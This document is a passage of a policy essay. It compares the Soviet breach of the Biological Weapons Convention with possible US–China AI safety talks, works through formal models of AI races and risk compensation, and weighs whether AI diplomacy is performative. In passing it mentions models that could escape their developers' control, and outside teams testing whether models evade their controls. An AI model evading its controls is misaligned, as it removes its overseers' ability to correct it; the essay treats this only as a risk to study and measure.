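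Those replies are unusually direct evidence that cooperation can provide cover. Soviet diplomats cited the convention, and the better relations it was part of, as reasons not to ask whether their government had broken it. The United States kept accusing the Soviet Union, but the tactic may have worked better on outsiders. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the meat story plausible, and Soviet officials travelled to Geneva and the United States in the late 1980s to present it.

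Meselson changed his mind after leading a team of Russian and American researchers to the city. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994) reported that they spent two years interviewing survivors and had rare access to public health records. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, and the researchers concluded that the laboratory was the source.

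Even this did not prove a breach of the convention, because a laboratory may handle anthrax to develop a vaccine. Investigators needed documents or an insider to show that the work was offensive.

### Two defectors and an admission

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments confronted Moscow privately in May 1990 and said they wanted to settle the matter without public discussion. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, took a written denial to the foreign ministry. Deputy minister Viktor Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Alibekov defected in 1992 and became known in the West as Ken Alibek.

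American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed the Soviet leadership about its biological weapons programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, but Leitenberg is certain from Politburo documents that he knew about it. Gorbachev lied about it in the same years that he made substantial concessions on missiles and tanks, so a leader can send sincere signals about some weapons while deceiving rivals about others.

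Leitenberg's best explanation is that Gorbachev was politically weak. He was losing Eastern Europe, facing demands for independence within the Soviet Union, and relying on hardliners in the army and the KGB, the security service that controlled much of his information. The US and British governments did not want to weaken him further, so they had a reason to keep the violation quiet.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, under American pressure, that the programme existed, and ordered it to end. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run it but never did. Further defections suggested that work was continuing, and in September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in Moscow on visits to each other's biological sites, including military ones.

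Reciprocity was contentious from the beginning. An American official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992) rejected a matching gesture, saying that Russia had to deal with a "20-year Soviet violation" while the United States had complied. The British government told Parliament that British and American experts had visited five sites in Russia, none of them military (Hansard, 1994). Hansard (1999) mentions four, probably because it omits the first visit, in November 1992.

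The visits confirmed what Washington and London already believed, but they never reached the military laboratories. Russian negotiators insisted on agreeing definitions and rules before any visits to those laboratories, and demanded access to American naval medical laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996 without a solution. Moscow later withdrew even its admission, and since Vladimir Putin took office its official position has been that the programme was purely defensive.

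A Russian request for equal access had a precedent in the INF Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The treaty's negotiators had written the rules before the first visit. In 1992 the three governments agreed on the principle but left the rules for later, which let officials who wanted no visits argue about the rules for years.

### Why Moscow cheated

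Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade on their 2012 book, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History*, and interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists. They could not say with confidence what the weapons were for, because the records of the original decision are still secret and none of the scientists had a high enough clearance to see them. Zilinskas' later account therefore reconstructs the motives from interviews, memoirs and studies of how the Soviet government usually made military decisions.

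Institutional interests are the best supported explanation for the violation. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Brezhnev, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. He and other leading scientists wanted money for molecular genetics, and they thought the government would pay for a weapon more readily than for medicine. Ovchinnikov reportedly said "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas concedes that the quotation may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the weapons programme since the 1950s, needed a success because colleagues in the defence ministry considered the programme useless. He offered the scientists funding, and their research offered the programme a new purpose.

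Zilinskas raises the possibility that Brezhnev approved the biological programme partly to satisfy critics of détente. At a Politburo meeting in 1971, Brezhnev reportedly told such critics that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while", and promised that big military programmes would continue. If so, his approval was a secret version of the concessions that American presidents made with underground tests and submarines.

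The risk of being caught was low. Suppose a state gains G from a secret programme, others have a probability q of proving the violation, and proof would cost the state K. Cheating pays when

G > qK.

With G = 10 and K = 40, Moscow gains from cheating as long as q, the chance of proof, is below 25 per cent. The convention had no inspectors, so q depended on spies, satellites and luck. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a description of American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". K, the penalty if cheating was proved, was also uncertain. If proof had led only to angry speeches, with K = 5, Moscow would have gained from cheating even if it was certain to be caught.

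The belief that the Americans were cheating too is harder to assess, because the United States had encouraged it. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation had stopped by the middle of the year.

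The 2012 book acknowledged that these false stories had done damage and may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg was more doubtful, concluding from interviews with officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He also found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

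Some people in the Soviet system may also have sincerely believed in the American threat, while others used it as a convenient argument. The KGB regularly told laboratory staff that the United States had an offensive programme but never showed them evidence, and some scientists found these briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, though they may not have told the officials who set budgets.

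American openness did little to correct the Soviet belief in an American programme. In August 1972, Soviet health minister Boris Petrovsky visited former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the tour was superficial. The visit could show only that weapons work had stopped in those buildings, so Soviet officials who wanted to go on believing in the programme could suppose it had moved to universities and private companies.

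### What the convention changed

The Soviet biological weapons programme was already 43 years old when the Central Committee expanded it, and the expansion came before the Soviet Union signed the convention. R Street instead writes that the Soviet Union began to develop biological weapons on a massive scale "immediately after signing". The convention did not create the programme, and the scientists' desire for money, Smirnov's need for a success and the general staff's worries about the United States and China would all have existed without it.

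The treaty may still have made the expansion more attractive. Moscow stopped opposing a ban in the same year that it approved the new programme, so Soviet leaders probably considered the two decisions together. A ban would make it harder for the United States to restart its own programme, which would prolong a Soviet monopoly. But the United States had ended that programme in 1969 mainly because it saw little military use for the weapons. Nixon's decision created the opportunity for a monopoly, and the convention at most extended it.

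The evidence that the treaty helped the Soviet programme by lulling other governments is mixed. Intelligence on the programme was already thin before 1972, so a fall in Western vigilance cannot explain most of the ignorance. The United States also repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of violations in the late 1970s and the 1980s, which suggests that it had not been lulled. But the convention plausibly gave modest false reassurance, because it made the Soviet story about tainted meat easier to believe for people who assumed that Moscow would not sign a ban while expanding the banned programme.

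Because the biological weapons programme was illegal, Soviet officials classified it even more tightly than nuclear weapons and disguised much of it as civilian science. This secrecy protected the programme from foreign governments and from anyone at home who might have asked whether it was worth the money. It also reduced the weapons' military value, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists.

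In 1990 American and British officials could demand that the Soviet Union end its biological weapons programme because it had promised to in the convention. Without the treaty, they would have been asking it to give up a lawful programme. The first serious Soviet discussion of cutting back came in November 1986, when negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty made the Politburo expect foreign visitors at Soviet sites. The prospect of inspection under that separate agreement moved Soviet leaders further than 14 years of a ban without inspections. They still planned to keep the research and destroy only the stockpiles, and officials kept postponing the destruction, which apparently began only in late 1989.

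### What the United States lost

The United States did not give up its biological weapons in exchange for the Soviet signature, so it cannot have lost them through Soviet cheating. In 1972 it gave up the legal right to restart its biological weapons program. It might have wanted that right if it had known about Biopreparat, but it already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and it is hard to find a military task that would have required a new biological arsenal.

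More seriously, Western countries lost time they could have used to develop vaccines and treatments, because they did not know about the weapons. Zilinskas judges that all of NATO would have been poorly protected. The danger was mainly to America's allies. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet military could have delivered these weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China.

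The Soviet gain was also smaller than the size of the programme suggests. In 1990 the stockpiles still consisted of older kinds of weapon, although the new ones had passed their tests. CISSM's slides raise the possibility that the programme had "run amok", with enormous research and production but weak means of delivery and no clear plan for using the weapons. Moscow never used them in a war, and the only large number of deaths they are known to have caused was among Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk.

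The Soviet programme could still have caused a catastrophe through war or a worse accident, and the West's luck in escaping one does not justify bans without inspections. But the case weakens the claim that the side that cheats automatically gains a decisive edge.

### R Street's two warnings

R Street, a think tank, describes two ways a formal limit can favour the party that breaks it. A state can leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners are still organised around the old rules, or it can stay and cheat in secret. R Street cites the Washington Naval Treaty as its example of leaving and the convention as its example of cheating.

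In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. For about a decade they built ships that complied with the treaty. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, and R Street argues that this left the others with fleets shaped around limits their rival no longer accepted. In its view, the treaty had redirected the competition rather than stopping it, to the advantage of the country willing to leave.

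R Street thinks AI combines both dangers. Parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, are a poor measure of what it can do, so negotiators have nothing like tonnage to count. Research that a treaty allows would look the same as research it bans. R Street also worries that finance officials, including Bessent, will want a signed text to announce at a summit and will agree to technical limits they do not understand.

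The naval example is weaker than it looks. Japan had to give two years' notice and remained bound by the treaty until the end of 1936, so its withdrawal was not a surprise. The treaty had also held Japan to about three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States, which had the money and shipyards to build far more. Japanese naval hardliners hated the treaty partly because of that ratio. The United States had not built up to its limits in several classes of ship, so domestic thrift explains part of its unreadiness. Negotiators could limit the damage from an open withdrawal with a long notice period and plans to resume building.

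The biological case is stronger, but it shows only that a ban can fail when nobody can check it, which supports a narrower rule than R Street's. During some of the same years, the same Soviet government destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty in front of American inspectors. Inspection does not explain the whole difference, because missiles are easier to count than experiments and Gorbachev wanted the missile deal more. Still, a rule against all binding limits would have ruled out the INF Treaty as well as the convention.

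The convention also differs from anything Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI. It was itself a form of restraint, a complete ban on a class of weapons, and no exchanges on accidents or testing led up to it. A state engaged only in narrow safety cooperation has accepted no limit that it could secretly exceed. The case is a warning about the unverified ban that a series of small steps might lead to, more than about the steps themselves. It also strengthens the argument for starting with verification, because a US–China promise without inspectors would repeat the convention's main weakness, as the two countries' 2015 pledge against commercial hacking did.

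The Soviet case also gives reason to doubt that talking is always safe. The diplomacy of 1990 and 1991 was close to the private, continuous talks without new commitments that R Street recommends. It allowed Gorbachev to deny the programme repeatedly without public consequences. The Soviets also gained some technical knowledge without any agreement, because the US Defense Department had carelessly published details of its old weapons.

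From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it. American officials said it would expose government and company secrets without catching cheats. Arms Control Wonk's *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* called it close to ironic that Washington accused Russia of cheating while blocking a measure that might have settled the question. American AI companies would have at least as many secrets to protect from foreign inspectors as drug companies did.

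### Laboratories, battleships and data centres

How far the Soviet case applies to AI depends on what a treaty would limit. Battleships were hard to hide because they took years to build in a shipyard and had no civilian equivalent, although Japan still understated the weight of some of its cruisers. A biological laboratory can be an ordinary building, and its equipment and staff can serve medicine as well as war. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that any country with a large drug industry has this problem. The table compares battleships and biological laboratories with the training of a large AI model.

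| | Battleship | Biological laboratory | Large AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | The ship under construction | Buildings, but not their purpose | The data centre and its power supply, but not what it computes |
| Lawful activity that looks similar | None | Making vaccines and medicines | Serving customers or training permitted models |
| What inspectors would need | Measurements of the ship | Access to rooms, records and staff | Counts of chips, records of their use and tests of the model |
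| What they could still miss | Some extra weight | Work moved to another site | Better training methods or copies of a finished model |

The largest training runs are easier to find than a secret laboratory because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A limit on computing power would therefore give inspectors something they could roughly count, even though they could learn little from a model's parameters. R Street's comparison with biology fits better if the treaty bans a particular ability, such as helping to design a weapon, because a company could add that ability to an existing model with far less computing power, and inspectors would have to test the model to find it.

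Computing power also becomes a worse measure over time. As researchers learn to get more from each chip, a state could stay below a fixed ceiling and still build a model that the negotiators had meant to prevent. Governments would have to lower the ceiling regularly, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with their limits, or accept that the agreement would restrain them less each year even if everyone obeyed it.

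## How reassurance from safety talks could speed up a race

The Soviet Union exploited the Biological Weapons Convention by lying. But safety talks could speed up a race even between two honest governments, if what they learn makes them less afraid of the technology.

A racing government hurries because it fears its rival and takes care because it fears the technology. Talks can reduce both fears. American officials would have less reason to rush if they learned that Chinese laboratories test thoroughly and have made no breakthrough, but less reason to wait if the same meeting gave them a better way to keep a model under control. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs worried that the test ban would reassure Americans about the Soviet Union and lead them to build too little. Reassurance about AI itself would instead encourage faster development. It could do so even if the talks were secret, so this effect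 is separate from any public legitimacy the talks bring.

### A small model

A simple model shows how the two fears combine. Let *s* be the speed at which a state develops AI, *b* the benefit of each unit of speed, *L* the state's loss from an accident, and *ĥ* the hazard it perceives. The benefit *b* includes what the state hopes to gain by getting ahead and what it fears from falling behind. The state chooses *s* to maximise

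*b*·*s* − *ĥ*·*L*·*s*²/2.

The square means that doubling the speed makes an accident four times as likely, on the assumption that hurried developers skip more and more of their checks. A little more speed brings an extra benefit of *b* and an extra expected loss of *ĥLs*. The state stops accelerating when these are equal, at

*s* = *b*/(*ĥL*).

The state may have misjudged the danger. If the true hazard is *h*, the true probability of an accident is *h*·*s*²/2.

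Suppose *b*/*L* is 0.05 and the state correctly perceives a hazard of 0.10. It chooses a speed of 0.5 and runs a risk of 1.25 per cent. Talks then halve the hazard it perceives, so it doubles its speed to 1. If the talks cut the true hazard only to 0.08, the risk rises to 4 per cent. Even if the true hazard also halves, the risk is 2.5 per cent, twice what it was before the talks, because doubling the speed quadruples the risk while halving the hazard only halves it. Economists call this kind of response risk compensation.

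| Case | Perceived hazard | True hazard | Speed | Risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.25% |
| Both hazards halve | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.5% |
| True hazard falls less | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 | 4% |
| Both halve, but chips cap speed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| True hazard falls less, and chips cap speed | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.44% |
| True hazard falls less, and *b* halves | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1% |

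When both hazards halve, the state's benefit minus its expected loss doubles from 0.0125 to 0.025 as a share of *L*, so accepting more danger in return for much more progress is not a mistake for the state. Other countries could still object, because an accident might harm them too and *L* counts only the state's own loss.

When the true hazard falls only to 0.08, the state's net gain drops to 0.010. The technology has become safer, but the state ends up worse off than before the talks because they gave it false reassurance.

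Even honest talks can produce false reassurance. Two countries might compare tests for help with pathogens, find that their models pass, and relax about dangers the tests never covered. Leaders might count on an incident channel that nobody has used in an emergency. Similar results from Shanghai AI Lab and Anthropic are good evidence that both understand the known risks, but if both labs' tests miss the same danger, the second result makes people more confident even though the models are no safer.

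### When reassurance lowers the risk

The result changes if something limits how much the state can speed up. Suppose a shortage of chips caps its speed at 0.6. If the true hazard halves, the risk falls to 0.9 per cent, below where it started. If the true hazard falls only to 0.08, the risk still rises, to 1.44 per cent.

More generally, if talks multiply the true hazard by *k* and the speed by *m*, they lower the risk only when

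*k*·*m*² < 1.

A state whose true hazard has halved can therefore go up to 41 per cent faster before the extra speed cancels the benefit. If the hazard has fallen only from 0.10 to 0.08, the limit is 12 per cent.

Less fear of the rival would lower *b*. If talks halved both *b* and the perceived hazard, the state would keep its old speed, and any true improvement in safety would reduce the risk. A smaller fall in *b* could be enough to keep the talks from raising the risk. With the true hazard at 0.08 and no cap on speed, the fall has to be at least 44 per cent. But talks can remove only the part of *b* that comes from fear. A president who thinks the winner of the race will take everything still wants to win after learning that the other side is careful.

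The effect of reassurance on risk also depends on the model's assumption that each extra unit of speed is worth as much as the last. If each doubling of speed were worth the same instead, a state that correctly learned that the hazard had halved would speed up by 41 per cent, and the risk would not change. If the gains levelled off faster than that, accurate reassurance would lower the risk, though false reassurance could still raise it.

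Whether talks raise or lower the risk therefore depends on how much they reduce the actual hazard, the perceived hazard and each state's fear of its rival, and on how freely each state can speed up. The effect may differ between the two countries. China is short of advanced chips, so talks might make its AI safer without speeding up development much, while American laboratories have more room to accelerate. That difference would shrink as China built its own chips.

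A cap on resources is not always safer, though. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each company more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Whether it also raises the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. Above a critical size, fear of the technology no longer stops companies from racing, even though success has a negative expected value for them.

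### What formal models of AI races add

The small model has one state and no rival that responds. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included rivals in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much to invest in safety. Safety slows a team down, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. According to a summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team cuts safety to improve its odds of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. Robert Trager and colleagues later analysed this choice as a trade-off between safety and performance.

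The 2016 model also includes *enmity*, which measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous, so talks that persuade each government it could accept the other's success would reduce the danger.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery, Andrew Park and Trager studied what happens when competitors learn how capable their rivals are. Competitors race less hard if they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier found that this information makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. Emery and colleagues traced that result to the earlier study's assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the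 race safer.

Emery and colleagues also describe a case in which risk-taking continued after fear of a rival had faded. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay its bomb project for more calculations. His team showed that ignition was improbable, and the government pressed on, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose.

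The model closest to the question of reassurance is by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits and *β* the rate at which it lowers its rival's. If the firms start level with safety research and respond only to the current state of the race, they can sustain pacing only when the hazard of racing is at least

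(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Racing is also stable until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. One of the paper's examples uses *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, so restraint is stable only above a hazard of 0.5, and racing is stable up to 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms could settle into either restraint or racing. If the hazard fell to 0.4, they could only race. The firms know the true hazard, so even accurate news that it has fallen can end restraint.

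Faster safety research has the opposite effect, because a firm gives up less by pacing itself when the safe speed is closer to its top speed. If the hazard beyond the safety line is constant and *g* rises to 0.8, the lower limit drops to 0.2, and pacing is possible again at a hazard of 0.4. Negotiators therefore have a reason to prefer work that speeds up safety research over a single fix that makes current models less dangerous, though in practice one exchange could do both.

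*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that a firm that stops can never restart, and that only further development is dangerous. Lowering the hazard raises the limit on how far the leading firm will go. With the values from one of the paper's examples, lowering the starting hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that limit from about 3.5 to 5.2 units of technology, and the total chance of disaster on the way there from 78 to 83 per cent. Reassurance makes the outcome worse here too, though by much less than in the small model. The firms may also stop before they reach the limit.

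Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that safety improvements reduce risk overall, even though laboratories respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each initially uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure Gan took from a scenario and does not present as an estimate. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories still used half their computing power on capability, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. Instead, they raise that share to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

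The laboratories lose about a quarter of the safety gain by going faster, and up to 34 per cent for the larger improvements Gan tried. Talks raise the risk when this loss is above 100 per cent. When both hazards halve in the small model, the state loses 300 per cent of the gain without a cap on speed and 44 per cent with one.

The laboratories respond less in Gan's model partly because speed is harder to increase. Quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. The prize also dominates their decisions, and making safety research 10 per cent more productive changes the value of a month's delay by only 2 per cent at their usual speed. These assumptions seem more realistic than assuming that a state can double its speed at will. But Gan models companies under one government, and a state that sees AI as a matter of survival might respond differently.

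Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so it is a domestic counterpart to narrow safety cooperation. In the model, if the accord led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, capability research would rise to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from customers, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. If the laboratories also accepted a common limit on capability research, the risk would fall to about 4 per cent.

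### An experiment with two-player races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished. Each person ran a company developing a technology and competed against one other player. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved them forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round, 2 or 2.4 units of game money compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe.

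The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. But winners, and players who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

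Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added a 10 per cent group later, and their paper is inconsistent about how it compares with the other two. A figure caption says the two higher-risk groups played Unsafe more often than the 10 per cent group, but the regression estimates suggest they played it less often, and that difference is not statistically significant.

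The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind was associated with 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one full statistical model and 27 per cent in another. The first result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and the second was not (*p* = 0.113). When both had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead were instead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks.

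The evidence that players copied each other is stronger. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This is still a correlation, because each choice also depended on what had happened earlier in the game. In the game, setbacks hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hit both countries.

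### Talks that show who is ahead

Every player could see who was ahead, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if governments that had been guessing found out through talks. Its results fit the worry that a government will take more risks if it learns it is behind, but they fit better with the hope that a government will be more careful if it sees its rival being careful.

That favours talks about how each side tests its models over talks about how capable the models are. But the two are hard to separate, because a laboratory that explains how it tested a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may also reveal how good the model is at them. If McGuire is right that fear of falling behind drives Chinese policy, evidence of a large American lead could make Beijing hurry. Washington could become alarmed if the talks showed that the gap was small.

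In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm's rival sees its models only six months late, the firm can race unnoticed for that time. With *g* at 0.5, it would build a lead worth three months of development at full speed. This supports openness about capabilities between rivals that are already pacing themselves and need to catch cheating. The United States and China have no agreement to pace themselves. Until they do, sharing only safety methods is the safer choice, and they could add information about capabilities once they had a limit to check. Governments would still have to weigh this choice against the trust threshold, since a government that knows nothing about its rival's progress may find promises of restraint hard to believe.

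None of these papers measures the effect of reassurance in real AI diplomacy. To do so, researchers would need to ask officials and laboratory leaders confidentially, before and after a round of talks, how likely they think a serious accident is and how much they think they would lose by falling behind. They would also need records of planned training runs and of how long laboratories test their models before release. An outside team could track the actual danger by trying to make each new model evade its controls, using methods it did not share with the laboratories.

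A before-and-after comparison would still not separate the effect of the talks from that of everything else that happened that month. A government could get better evidence by briefing a randomly chosen half of its laboratories on what it had learned, and the rest several weeks later. If the first group cut its testing time and the outside team found its models no safer, the briefing would have produced false reassurance.

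## Gaining a reputation for responsibility while accelerating

Only the few participants in safety talks learn anything from them, so everyone else judges a government's conduct on AI by its speeches, the agreements it signs and the summits it hosts. If those are enough to make it look responsible, it can gain some of the benefits of restraint without accepting any limits, and may find it easier to develop AI faster.

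### What a good reputation buys

Neutral states vote in the United Nations and choose whose models and data centres to buy. Allies decide whether to share intelligence and join export controls. A government's own public can tolerate the spending and risk or vote against them, and its scientists can refuse to work on the next model.

The commercial reward may be the largest. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing gains influence abroad even if its engagement is "more performative than substantive". If other countries copy Chinese rules on registering models and labelling their output, Chinese products will already comply. An American company would have to build a special version, censor some answers or stay out of those markets. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to compete for this influence, so they have a reason to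 stress it. They do not estimate how many sales it brings.

A reputation for responsibility is easy to gain because the promises are vague and outsiders cannot inspect the laboratories. Owners can call almost any system "safe" or "human-centric". The audience may not even need to believe the promises. A poor country that receives free training has reason to praise the giver whatever it thinks of the giver's laboratories, so its praise is weak evidence that it believed them.

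### China's offer to developing countries

In October 2023, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative. It supported an international institution for AI within the United Nations, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American AI safety organisation. The Initiative also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, so it combined a call for safety with a complaint about American policy.

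On 17 July 2026, Xi announced the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending for the first time, according to DW. The Shanghai-based organization has 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and its founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, and Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership.

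In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called China a "responsible major country" and said AI must stay "always under human control". He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and gave 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. Divided equally among the roughly 130 members of the G77, the UN's bloc of developing countries, the course places come to about eight per country each year. This help is useful, but providing it is a very small sacrifice for China compared with slowing the development of a large model.

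Xi openly wanted AI to keep advancing quickly, galloping like a fine horse "with both speed and stability". Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that, during the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model, and Huawei displayed a powerful new computing system. China's AI sector was expected to grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). The state had set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan the year before.

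Open models make it harder to keep AI under human control. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it. Chinese open models have had more than 10 billion downloads, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Developing countries like them because they are often cheaper than American ones. Releasing these models makes China look generous to those countries, but American officials worried about terrorists using them see it as reckless.

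### Whether Chinese concern is performative

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former China adviser at the US State Department, suggests that China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad" (*MAD problem*, The Economist, 2026). The article also reports that the documents for DeepSeek's V4 model omitted safeguards common at American laboratories. But it offers other possible reasons for lax testing in China, including that developers are short of time and money and that their models are not yet powerful enough to pose the gravest dangers.

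Fedasiuk's own article with Wong contains some of the best evidence against the broad version of his claim. Under China's 2023 rules, a company must register its model before offering it to the public, and the model must reflect "core socialist values". Under a national standard, developers should sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent, or 200 items, contain "illegal and negative" information. Other rules require companies to label text, pictures and video made by AI. These rules take up Chinese companies' time and limit the data they can use, and Beijing imposes them whether or not they impress foreigners.

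Most of these rules protect the Communist Party from unwelcome speech, though. A company could obey all the rules on political content and still release a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Wong and Fedasiuk say that China also aims to prevent bioterrorism and cybercrime, but the detailed requirements they describe mostly concern content. Kimmel adds that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. Binding regulation shows that Beijing is willing to restrict its companies, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing would delay a powerful model because the model might escape control.

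MIRI lists Chinese warnings about that danger, including several by leaders of China's AI Safety and Development Association. More speeches would not settle whether the speakers are sincere. But one of those leaders, Yi Zeng, also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, which probably would not help Chinese laboratories catch up if they had to pause too. He may well be sincere even if some diplomats who quote him are not.

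### America's declarations and its secret controls

In February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, many of them American allies. They agree to test military AI, train its operators and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, updated a month earlier, had similar requirements, so the Pentagon had to change little to follow the declaration.

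That August, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The first version of the declaration had also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version in November left this out. A general would want reliable weapons in any case, so careful testing is compatible with rapid expansion. The declaration may have made Replicator easier for allies to accept, but Washington had its own military reasons for the programme.

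The Carolina Principles of September 2026 are further from restraint. They call for governments to apply existing rules to AI where they can, avoid creating new AI regulators, and consider what is lost by delaying useful products. All the G20 members endorsed the nonbinding text, and their leaders are due to adopt it in December, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes a provision that reserves new regulation for matters existing rules cannot address. A government could use this provision to regulate a model that escapes its developer's control, because no older rule anticipated that, but a government that wants to do nothing can now cite the whole G20's agreement.

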